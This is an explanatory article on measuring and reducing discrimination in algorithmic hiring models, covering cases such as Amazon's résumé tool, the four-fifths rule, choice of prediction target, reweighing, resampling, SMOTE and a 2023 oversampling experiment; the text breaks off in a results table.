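# Reducing bias in hiring models before deployment: balanced training data and adversarial testing

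## How hiring models work and how discrimination in them is measured

A hiring model is a computer program that scores or ranks job applicants so that an employer can decide whom to interview. Such a model can discriminate against protected groups, which are defined by characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Developers have two main techniques for reducing this discrimination before releasing a model. Balancing means reweighting, resampling or adding training records so that groups have equal representation or equal outcomes in the data. Adversarial testing means probing the model with inputs built to expose discrimination, for example two résumés that differ only in the applicant's first name. The techniques an employer can use depend on the kind of model it has.

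### The kinds of model

A supervised model learns from records of people whose outcome the employer already knows. Each record pairs some features (words on the résumé, years of experience, answers to a questionnaire) with a target, the outcome that the model should predict, such as a past screening decision or a performance rating. In the simplest version the model computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

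where each x is a feature and each w is a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the recorded targets as closely as they can. The model then applies the same weights to a new applicant.

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, surveyed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic screening assessments. Eight built models from data on the client's past and current employees, and generally let the client choose what the model would predict, such as performance reviews, sales or how long people stayed. Others sold pre-built assessments, which suit a client with too few employees to train a model on but may fit its jobs badly. The employee data used to build a model contain no performance records for people the employer turned away.

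An embedding model instead converts a text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To rank applicants, the software computes a vector r for each résumé and a vector j for the job description, then sorts the résumés by cosine similarity, r·j / (|r||j|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. This calculation doesn't need any past hiring decisions. Any associations the model has between words and groups come mostly from the large body of general text its developer trained it on.

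In the newest arrangement, the employer prompts a general language model with a job description, a résumé and an instruction such as "rate this candidate from 1 to 10". Here too, the developer trained the model on data that the employer never sees.

An employer can rebalance the training data for a supervised model that it trains on its own records. Only the vendor can do this for a pre-built assessment. If the employer uses an off-the-shelf embedding model or a prompted language model, it has no training records to balance unless it fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own hiring data, and even then it can balance only the data it adds. Adversarial testing needs much less access, since anyone who can submit résumés and read the scores can test any of these systems.

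### How a model discriminates without knowing anyone's sex

The standard example is a résumé tool that Amazon built and dropped in the 2010s. Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), cites five people familiar with the work, who said a team had been writing programs since 2014 to review résumés and give candidates one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). In 2015 it emerged that the ratings for software developers and other technical roles were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", according to the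 passages of the Reuters report in Super Punch's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the training records cover 900 men, of whom recruiters advanced 180 (20%), and 100 women, of whom they advanced 10 (10%). Thirty of the women and none of the men have the word "women's" on their résumés, and recruiters advanced 3 of those 30. The success rate is then 10% for résumés with the word and 19.3% (187 of 970) for those without it. A model trained only on résumé words and outcomes, with no record of applicants' sex, will give "women's" a negative weight because doing so improves its predictions.

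The penalty in this example came from the recruiters' past decisions, not from the shortage of women. If recruiters had also advanced 20% of the women, and 6 of the 30 résumés containing the word, the word would not have helped predict the target and its weight would have been about zero, even with women still only a tenth of the records. A shortage of women does harm when the model in effect looks for résumés that resemble those of existing staff, because a word that few current engineers use then counts against an applicant. Goodman describes Amazon's problem this way in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. She argues that a search for résumés like the ones in the training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Adding more women to the records helps with the shortage but does not correct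 biased past decisions.

"Women's" is a proxy, a feature that reveals a protected characteristic without naming it. Amazon edited the programs to treat such terms as neutral, but by early 2017 it had abandoned the tool because it could not ensure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*. That worry seems reasonable given the verbs. A single verb is weak evidence of a person's sex, but many weak proxies together can be strong evidence, and there are too many for any list of forbidden words to cover. If each of ten words is 1.3 times as common on men's résumés as on women's, and the words occur independently, then a résumé with all ten is about 14 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman, given equal numbers of each in the pool.

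### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The usual measurement starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the model advances. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. Suppose a model advances 300 of 600 men and 120 of 400 women:

- men's selection rate = 300 / 600 = 0.50
- women's selection rate = 120 / 400 = 0.30
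- women's impact ratio = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Under the US four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. If the men's rate stayed the same, the model would have to advance 160 women rather than 120 to reach that ratio. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures and is a way to identify adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the cause or intent. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic.

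The rule comes with exceptions in both directions. In the text in force at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is something that enforcement agencies will "generally" regard as evidence of adverse impact. But a smaller gap may still count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, as the EEOC (2024) sets out. Both cases are easy to construct:

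| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Easily (p ≈ 0.65, Fisher's exact test) |
| 300 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 0.60 | Hardly (about 6 standard errors) |
| 10,000 of 20,000 | 9,000 of 20,000 | 0.90 | No (about 10 standard errors) |

The top row fails the four-fifths rule because of two people, while the bottom row passes even though a thousand more women would have advanced if women had advanced at the same rate as men.

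Software developers have often treated the four-fifths rule, a regulator's rule of thumb about what counts as evidence, as the definition of unlawful discrimination. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how this happened. Disparate impact is the legal doctrine under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. A claim starts with statistical evidence and a choice of comparison population, then turns to whether the employer had a business need for the practice and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. An influential 2015 computer-science paper reduced this process to one formula, under which a data set "has disparate impact" when the ratio is 0.8 or less. Watkins et al. point out that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and that a ratio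 below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding against an employer.

The 2015 formula divides by the selection rate of the majority group, whereas the regulation divides by the rate of the group selected most often. If a pool has 600 women and 400 men, and the model advances 30% of the women and 50% of the men, the 2015 formula gives 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67. The model passes, even though the women's impact ratio under the regulation is 0.60. The result also depends on whether selections or rejections are compared. If a model advances 90% of men and 80% of women, its impact ratio of 0.89 passes, but it rejects women at twice the rate of men.

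These mistakes matter in practice because the four-fifths formula spread to the software that developers use to check their models. Of seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined, six suggested an 80% threshold, and one of those, Aequitas, gave a "pass" to models that met it. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, offered no threshold. In the 2019 survey, all the vendors that made concrete claims about removing bias did so in terms of equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule.

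The impact ratio is still useful because it is quick to compute and hard to misread. A ratio of 0.60 on a thousand applicants is a good reason to investigate the model. But a good ratio is weak evidence that a model is fair, and anyone who reports the ratio should include the counts and a significance test.

Many models output a score, so their selection rates, and therefore the impact ratio, also depend on the cut-off the employer chooses. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve of the same width, with the women's average half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that advances 84% of men gives an impact ratio of 0.82. The ratio falls to 0.62 if the cut-off advances 50% of men, and to 0.37 if it advances 10%. A developer who tests at a lenient cut-off can therefore pass a model that will fail once an employer with few vacancies starts using it. Raghavan and colleagues add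 that such results hold only for the kind of applicants in the test sample, so figures from recent graduates in Michigan who want sales jobs may be a poor guide to results for warehouse applicants in New York.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that rescinding the Guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact. The ratio is simple arithmetic and will remain useful whatever happens to the Guidelines.

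### Validity

Impact ratios don't measure validity, which is how well a model's scores predict performance on the job. A lottery, for example, has an expected impact ratio of 1.00 for every group but doesn't predict performance at all. The most direct evidence of validity is a correlation between scores and some measure of later work, such as sales. Under the Guidelines, an employer may also show that the test samples the work, as a coding exercise does, or that it measures a trait the job requires.

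Validity and adverse impact can vary independently, so a developer has to measure both. Amazon's tool seems to have done badly on both. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that Amazon closed the project because the technology was returning results almost at random. If that is right, the tool would not have been worth using even with all its bias against women removed.

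A model may also predict well on average but err for one group. Predictive bias means the same score corresponds to different average performance in different groups. If women who score 70 go on to outperform men who score 70, the model underrates women, and the impact ratio alone will not show this.

### Reacting to a cue, and unequal results

Bias in a hiring model can mean that the model reacts to a cue of group membership, such as a first name or the word "women's", or that it selects members of different groups at different rates. A model can do well on either of these and badly on the other.

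A hiring model might ignore names but prefer applicants with no gaps in their employment, advancing 60% of those without a gap and 10% of those with one. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women have no gap, the model advances 50% of men (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%) and 35% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.70. A test that swaps names would miss this disparity, because changing John to Mary on a résumé would not change the model's decision.

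In a pool where 40% of the men and 50% of the women are qualified, a model might advance every qualified man but only four in five qualified women because it marks down female names. Both selection rates would be 40%, giving an impact ratio of 1.00. Yet one in five qualified women would be rejected when she would have advanced under a man's name. This is disparate treatment, and it can't be detected from the selection rates.

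A paired-résumé test is an adversarial test that detects whether a model reacts to a cue, such as a name, by scoring two résumés that differ only in that cue. It doesn't require real applicants. To measure selection rates, testers need real applicants, or at least a realistic sample, and must know which group each person belongs to. Balancing the training data is aimed mainly at selection rates. It may also weaken a model's reaction to a name, but confirming this requires a test.

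### Where each technique comes in

Before training, a developer chooses what the model will predict, checks the records and balances them, for instance by reweighing (giving some records more influence) or oversampling (repeating some records).

During training, the developer can add a constraint that penalises the model for unequal selection rates, or use adversarial training. Despite the name, adversarial training is not a kind of adversarial testing. It sets a second model to recover the protected characteristic from the first model's output or internal workings, and adjusts the first model until the second one does little better than guessing. The procedure changes the model's weights. An adversarial test changes only the inputs and leaves the model exactly as it was, so it can expose a fault but cannot repair one. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "adversarial training" often means training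 on deliberately distorted inputs, which is different again.)

After training a model, developers measure its selection rates and run adversarial tests. Raghavan and colleagues found several vendors that built a model, tested it for adverse impact, changed the model or its data if they found any, and tested again. Two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, removed or downweighted features that correlated strongly with the protected characteristic, and said this reduced accuracy only slightly. Some loss is possible because a feature can carry information about both sex and skill. A developer can also adjust a model's scores without changing the model, by ranking each applicant only against members of the same group. That equalises selection rates and preserves the order within each group, but it treats individuals differently by group, and US law has prohibited the practice for employment tests since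 1991.

An employer that rents a language model or an embedding model is involved only at this last stage. It can rewrite the prompt, remove names from the résumés, move the cut-off or decide not to use the model, and it needs tests to determine which of these steps are necessary.

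## Choosing what the model predicts and checking the records it learns from

A developer who trains a model on an employer's own records must first choose what the model will predict. The ideal target is how well each applicant would do the job, but no employer has a record of that. Employers have only stand-ins, and the closer a stand-in is to job performance, the fewer people it covers. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a large US company that hires for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 and made a screening decision on every one. About 4,900 led to an interview and roughly 500 to a hire, and the researchers had performance ratings for only a small subset of those hires.

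| Target | Who has a recorded value | How bias can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past screening decision | Every applicant | The model copies the recruiters' preferences |
| Offer or hire | Applicants who had an interview | The model copies the interviewers' preferences |
| Supervisor rating | Employees | Supervisors may underrate a group |
| Sales or output | Employees whose work someone can count | Some groups may get worse shifts, territories or support |
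| Retention | Employees who joined long enough ago | People leave employers that treat them badly |

### Copying past decisions

St George's Hospital Medical School in London based its automated admissions screening on past decisions. A member of staff wrote a program to choose applicants for interview and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The program inferred race from surname and place of birth, and gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial on the official inquiry, reports that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 people would have filled about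 one interview place in eight.

The program's author judged it by how often it agreed with the panel, and by that measure it was excellent. But that measure can favour a biased model. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 200 of each could do the job well. Recruiters advance all 200 capable men but only 120 of the capable women. A model that copies the recruiters will match 100% of the recorded decisions. A model that advances all 400 capable applicants will disagree with 80 of those decisions and score 92%, so a developer who keeps the more "accurate" model will keep the biased one. Developers usually hold back some records for testing, to catch a model that has merely memorised its training data. Testing on them won't reveal this bias, because the same recruiters made those decisions.

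### Supervisors' ratings

Ratings of people at work are closer to what an employer wants to know, but they are still opinions. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, explain how a gap in ratings gets into a model. If managers give men lower ratings, the words "my husband" in an interview answer help predict ratings because they are a proxy for sex, like "women's" on the résumés that Amazon's tool marked down. Suppose women average 3.4 out of 5, men average 3.0, and 95% of the people who say "my husband" are women. Those people then average 3.38, so a model that minimises its errors will raise their scores. It may also rank them above equally good women who don't mention a husband.

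How worrying this is depends on why the ratings differ. The largest body of evidence compares Black and white employees. McKay and McDaniel's *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006) combines 97 studies and about 110,000 workers. White employees scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on supervisors' ratings and 0.22 higher on objective measures. A gap of 0.28 can have a large effect on who counts as a top performer. Suppose ratings follow bell curves of equal width, and an employer labels as "top performers" everyone above a mark that 20% of white employees exceed. About 13% of Black employees will exceed it, so the target has an impact ratio of 0.66 before anyone trains a model.

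In McKay and McDaniel's data, the gap does not mostly disappear on objective measures, as it should if supervisors' prejudice explained all of it. Without one large government dataset, the gap is 0.21 on both ratings and objective measures. Other meta-analyses found differences between the two, but in opposite directions. The older *Fairness in Personnel Selection* found white employees 0.28 ahead of non-white employees on supervisors' ratings and level with them on objective results. Roth and colleagues (2003), whose results McKay and McDaniel review, found a larger gap on objective counts of work produced (0.32) than on ratings of it (0.09), though from only eight samples in all.

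The size of the gap seems to depend more on which aspect of performance the employer measures than on whether the measure is objective. McKay and McDaniel found a gap of 0.53 on tests of job knowledge, 0.35 on overall ratings, 0.21 on ratings of core tasks and 0.13 on ratings of helpful behaviour outside assigned duties. The rater's race also matters. In a 1985 meta-analysis that they cite, white raters put white employees 0.37 ahead, while Black raters put Black employees 0.45 ahead. McKay and McDaniel discuss rater bias, unequal opportunities and differences in cognitive test scores as possible causes, but call this discussion largely speculative. A developer who finds a gap in an employer's ratings therefore can't assume that prejudice explains all of it or none of it.

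The average gaps in job performance between women and men are close to zero. *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Proportionality Effects on Job Performance* found women 0.10 standard deviations ahead across 158 studies, with similar results for supervisors' ratings and for objective measures such as sales. Kordsmeyer et al. (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, found men ahead by a small to negligible margin among 20,199 employees of a wholesale company. Pay and promotion are riskier targets for a model to predict. Another meta-analysis, *When Can Women Close the Gap*, found that the tiny sex difference in performance evaluations (0.04) did not explain the difference in rewards.

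A near-zero average can also hide large gaps in opposite directions within one company. In *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a North American retail chain, where managers rated each person's current performance and future potential separately. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top rating for performance and 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. The same managers gave both ratings to the same people, so a model trained on this company's records could favour women or men depending on which rating the developer chose for it to predict.

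Benson and colleagues also tested which mark was misleading by following men and women who had received the same marks. The women had higher performance ratings the next year. This is predictive bias in the target itself, and any employer with two years of ratings can check for it. Discarding the biased potential marks has a drawback, though, because they did contain information about later performance. In the researchers' simulations, promoting people without regard to those marks or to sex lowered the average future performance of those promoted.

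### Output and retention

Counting sales or items scanned keeps a supervisor's opinion out of the measurement, but a supervisor's bias can still affect how well people work. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed new cashiers at a French grocery chain. Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average, but minority cashiers did significantly better than majority cashiers on days with unbiased managers. They scanned more slowly under managers who appeared biased, apparently because those managers interacted with them less, which led them to put in less effort. A model trained on scanning speed would therefore underrate minority applicants, even though the tills recorded it correctly.

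Unequal assignments have a similar effect. Some studies in McKay and McDaniel's collection cover police forces in which Black and white officers worked in areas with different crime rates, so the two groups had different chances to make arrests. A developer can partly correct for this by comparing people only with others on the same shift or in the same territory.

Retention is easy to record, but it is hard to interpret because people may leave over how their employer treats them. At the retail chain Benson and colleagues studied, men were more likely than women to leave, especially after the company had passed them over for promotion, so leaving was partly a response to how the company treated people. If an employer drives out members of one group, a model that predicts retention will rate applicants from that group as worse hires.

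### The people the employer turned away

An employer finds out how someone performs only by hiring them. If recruiters have rarely hired theatre graduates, a model has almost no data on how well theatre graduates do the job, even if many have applied.

Applicants who had no interview have no hiring outcome, so some developers train on the screening decision instead, and others record these applicants as failures. Li and colleagues rejected both methods because they treat a recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality. They trained only on people who had interviews, with the eventual hiring decision as the target. But if recruiters hold women to a higher standard than men, the women who get interviews will be better than women applicants in general, and the model will overrate women.

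Their main idea was to give the model a reason to select applicants it knows little about. An ordinary supervised model ranks applicants by the predicted chance that an interview would lead to a hire. Their exploring model adds a bonus:

score = p̂(x) + α √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average applicant, p̂(x) is the predicted chance of a hire, and V grows with the variation in each feature in the records the model has already learned from. The constant α, set to 1.96, scales the bonus. For a single yes-or-no feature such as a theatre degree, if 100 of 10,000 past records have it, the bonus adds 0.195 to the score of an applicant who has it too. If 1,000 records have it, the bonus is 0.059. The bonus therefore shrinks as outcomes come in, and if the unfamiliar applicants do badly, the model stops selecting them.

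Li and colleagues trained both models on 2016–17 data and applied them to 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019. The models selected as many people as the recruiters had, and the researchers retrained the models on the new outcomes after every 100 applicants.

| | Applicants | Recruiters' choices | Supervised model | Exploring model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
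| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews that lead to a hire | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models produced far more hires per interview than the recruiters did. The supervised model selected more women but cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half. Counting Black and Hispanic applicants as one group, these shares imply an impact ratio of 0.60 for them under the recruiters and 0.22 under the supervised model. The exploring model selected Black and Hispanic applicants at the highest rate, but the impact ratio for Asian applicants was 0.40. An employer that adopted such a model would therefore still have to measure its selection rates.

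The figures of 32% and 27% are estimates because many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes from similar applicants who were. For example, if recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of a certain kind and the model would select all applicants of that kind, each one interviewed counts twenty times. This works only if recruiters weren't using information missing from the data to identify strong candidates. To check, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. Applicants chosen by the stricter recruiters were no more likely to be hired, which suggests that recruiters weren't using such information to pick better candidates.

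The evidence is good for a simulation on past records, but it is not from a live trial, and the models could learn only from applicants the recruiters had also chosen. Exploration also does not correct a biased target. The hiring teams graded candidates partly on "cultural fit", so a model that explores widely will still learn the teams' idea of who fits.

### Checks to run before balancing

Balancing changes how much each record counts, so a developer first needs to know what is in the records. The basic check is a table of counts and outcome rates for each group in each job, because figures pooled across jobs can mislead. Suppose an employer advances 10% of applicants for engineering jobs and 40% for support jobs, men and women alike. If 400 men and 100 women apply for engineering, and 100 men and 400 women for support, the pooled rates are 16% for men and 34% for women. A developer who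 balanced the pooled data would create a bias against women within each job.

The number of successful applicants in the training data matters as much as the total number of applicants. Li and colleagues' training period had 48,719 applicants but only about 300 hires. Black and Hispanic people made up under 5% of the company's hires overall, so the model probably had no more than 15 successful examples from those groups. Giving those examples extra weight would not make them more varied.

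Many records lack the applicant's sex or race. The application form at St George's had no question about race, and the inquiry recommended adding one so that schools could monitor their decisions. Raghavan and colleagues point out that employers typically don't collect some characteristics, such as sexual orientation. Dropping the incomplete records can make the impact ratio misleading. Suppose an employer advances 150 of 500 men, 40 of 200 women and 60 of 300 people who did not state their sex. Among those who did, women's impact ratio is 0.67. If 100 of the 300 are women, the true ratio could be as low as 0.44, or women could be the more selected group, depending on how many of the 60 were women.

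A developer can look for proxies by training a simple classifier to predict sex or race from the hiring model's features, then testing it on records held back from training. A common measure is the chance that the classifier will rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Li and colleagues' supervised model scored 0.64 on the equivalent measure for predicting hires. If a sex classifier scored 0.90 on the same features, those features would predict sex far better than they predict who is hired. Rottman and colleagues warn that word use alone can reveal a writer's demographic group. A high score means that deleting names will not hide an applicant's group. It doesn't prove that the hiring model will discriminate, because that information improves its predictions only if the target differs between groups. A low score is weak reassurance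 because a more powerful model may find patterns that a simple one misses.

The same method can measure how far current employees resemble applicants. If a classifier can easily tell the two apart, a model trained on employees will have to score many people unlike anyone in its training data. This matters most for tools such as pymetrics, which uses a client's current employees as its positive examples. Raghavan and colleagues note that existing employees have to sit a custom-built test so that the vendor can link their answers to their performance, and that those who find the time may not be typical. Pooling data from several companies provides more records, but they fit each company's jobs less well.

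### What vendors disclose

An employer that buys a hiring tool depends on the vendor to have done this work. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors' websites in April 2019, it was hard to tell whether the vendors had. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed compliance or adverse impact in their own assessments, and three of those seven named the four-fifths rule. Most did not make clear whether they had validated their models, or on whom. Good & Co, a partial exception, published fairly rigorous validation studies of its psychometric questions and an audit of scores by group, but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended candidates on "culture fit".

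Some vendors' claims did not address the problem of the target. Knockri, which analysed video interviews, attributed its lack of bias to a "full spectrum database", but such a database would not correct biased ratings. Good & Co and Teamscope scored applicants on their fit with an existing team. A single team has so few records that checks by group are almost impossible. The review covered only public websites, so vendors may have been doing more than they disclosed.

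Evidence of change since then is patchy. HireVue has become more open. In a peer-reviewed journal, Rottman and colleagues, who work there, published two of its methods for reducing group differences, with tests on real video interviews. They also wrote that other companies' specific techniques are often unknown. In 2025 Li and colleagues wrote that most firms still give no details of their algorithms, and they could find no report of a firm that used an exploring model for hiring.

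## Balancing the training data and measuring the effect

A developer can balance training data by the number of records from each group or by each group's success rate. For example, the data might cover 600 men, of whom recruiters advanced 300 (50%), and 400 women, of whom they advanced 120 (30%). If the developer counts every woman's record one and a half times, the data contain the equivalent of 600 women, 180 of them successful. The headcounts now match, but the women's success rate is still 30%, so a model will still learn to associate signs of being a woman with rejection. If the developer instead adds 160 copies of successful women's records, the data contain 560 women's records, 280 of them successful, matching the men's 50% success rate.

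Equal headcounts matter when a feature predicts the outcome differently in different groups. Suppose each extra point on a questionnaire predicts an extra half point in women's later ratings but no change in men's. A linear model fitted to 900 men and 100 women with a similar spread of answers will give the questionnaire a weight of 0.05, because it averages across both groups and 90% of the people are men. With equal headcounts the weight is 0.25, which is closer to the correct value for women (0.5) but further from the correct value for men (0).

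### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a way to equalise outcomes without adding or deleting anyone. Each record gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In the example, women are 40% of the records and 42% of all applicants succeeded, so successful women would make up 16.8% of the records if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 12%, so the fraction is 0.168 / 0.12 = 1.40.

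| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful women | 120 | 1.40 | 168 |
| Rejected women | 280 | 0.83 | 232 |
| Successful men | 300 | 0.84 | 252 |
| Rejected men | 300 | 1.16 | 348 |

Both groups now have a success rate of 42% (168 of 400 and 252 of 600). The headcounts and the overall success rate are unchanged. During training, the software multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight, so a mistake about a successful woman counts 1.40 times as much as it would without weighting. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on bias-mitigation methods, reweighing works with any model that can use such weights.

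The weights are unreliable when groups are small. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, of whom four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted. The only rejected man gets a weight of 2, so anything unusual in his record counts double. A developer who splits the records by race and age as well as sex will create many groups this small.

### Copying and deleting records

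Some training software can't use weights, but a developer can get much the same result by resampling. In the example, this means adding 48 copies each of successful women and rejected men, and deleting 48 rejected women and 48 successful men, all picked at random. Oversampling only adds records, like the 160 copies above, while undersampling only deletes them. To bring the women's success rate up to 50% by undersampling, the developer would have to discard 160 of the 280 rejected women, more than half of the data on that group. Oversampling keeps every record, but the model may memorise details of the few people whose records are copied repeatedly.

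Kamiran and Calders also tried a less random way of choosing records, called "preferential sampling", which first trains a preliminary model to rank everyone. Among the people closest to the borderline, it then copies successful women and deletes rejected women, and does the reverse for men, because they assumed that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases. A more drastic variant, "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes. In the example, it would relabel the 48 highest-ranked rejected women as successful and the 48 lowest-ranked successful men as rejected.

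They tested these methods on US census records by predicting whether a person's income was above $50,000. A decision tree trained on the raw data predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Removing the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing and random resampling did reasonably well, but not as well as preferential sampling. The tree could use sex as an input in that run, but results were very similar when the models could not, which isn't surprising because the census records people as "husband" or "wife".

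### Synthetic records

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique of 2002, invents new records instead of copying old ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, set out the rule:

new record = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a real record from the group that needs more records, xⱼ is one of its five nearest neighbours in the same group, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one successful woman has 4 years of experience and a test score of 70, and her neighbour has 6 years and a score of 80. If λ is 0.3, the synthetic woman has 4.6 years of experience and a score of 73. The developer labels her as successful too.

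SMOTE was designed for rare outcomes, such as tumours in mammograms. To balance hiring data, a developer has to apply it separately to each combination of group and outcome. It suits a short list of numbers much better than a résumé. The midpoint between two résumés' word counts may not match any text a person would write. Intharah and colleagues also report that both theory and experiments are unfavourable to SMOTE when records have very many features. Half of the published datasets they examined had nine features or fewer, whereas a language model may turn one interview answer into several hundred.

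### Résumés with the cue swapped

A developer can also add a copy of every résumé with the cue to sex or race changed and the outcome kept the same. If recruiters advanced Emily, the data now also include an identical résumé from Thomas, marked as advanced. In the running example, this gives 1,000 résumés with male cues and 1,000 with female cues, with 420 successes in each group. The cue then carries no information about the outcome, and a linear model will give it a weight of zero.

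This protects only against the cues that the developer swaps. If the program changes first names but leaves "women's chess club" in place, the model can still penalise résumés that mention the club. It also does not help with real differences between the groups' résumés. The model that ignored names but marked down employment gaps, and so had an impact ratio of 0.70, would behave as before.

The number of gender cues to swap depends on the language. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) describes swaps in three places: the profile summary, the job title, and the titles and descriptions of past jobs. English profiles often came out nearly unchanged because English has few grammatical markers of gender. The rewriting occasionally altered other content, so people had to check the pairs by hand. Cues to other characteristics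 are harder to swap. A foreign university may hint at an applicant's ethnicity, but it is also part of the applicant's qualifications, so a developer who changes the university also changes the qualifications.

### How to measure the effect

A developer should set aside the test records before balancing the data. Otherwise, copies of the same person can end up in both the training and the test data, and the model will look better than it is. This mistake is common. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of 300 uses of SMOTE that 37% resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. They also cite a review of research on premature birth, in which more than 20 studies had near-perfect scores that fell sharply when the reviewers split the data first.

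The test records also have to keep their natural proportions. If a developer adds the 160 copies of successful women to the test data as well, a model that reproduces the recruiters' decisions perfectly will have an impact ratio of 1.00 in the test but 0.60 among real applicants.

Finally, the developer has to hold the number of people selected constant when making the comparison. The 160 extra successes raise the overall success rate in the training data from 42% to 50%, so a model that advances everyone with a predicted chance of success above 50% will probably advance more people of both sexes. Advancing more people tends to raise the impact ratio by itself, and the developer may credit balancing with that improvement.

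### An experiment on 2,501 applicants

Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues avoided these mistakes in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023). They had records of 2,501 applicants for US service-industry jobs. About 37% were White, 28% Black and 19% Hispanic. The target was the employer's own screening decision, which advanced 60% of White, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants. The impact ratios relative to White applicants were 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

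The models used transcripts of five recorded interview answers and a questionnaire that scored applicants on 16 traits, such as sociability and work ethic. The researchers converted the transcripts into numbers in six different ways. They combined 14 sets of features with 11 training algorithms, and for each of these 154 combinations they altered the training data so that the impact ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants were 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4. They removed successful Black and Hispanic applicants to reach 0.6 and added them to reach the higher ratios. The added applicants were either copies of real ones or synthetic ones made with SMOTE, and the researchers made versions with and without equal headcounts. They trained models on each altered version and on the unaltered data three times, using a different two-thirds of the applicants each time, which produced 9,702 models. They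 tested every model on the remaining third, which they left unaltered, and selected the applicants with the top half or the top tenth of scores.

The models that matter most are the accurate ones, because an employer would choose those. These are the results for the best model of each kind when it selected half of the applicants:

| Features | Training data | Accuracy | Black/White ratio | Hispanic/White ratio |
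| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | Unaltered | 0.602 | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Questionnaire | Equal outcomes | 0.587 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
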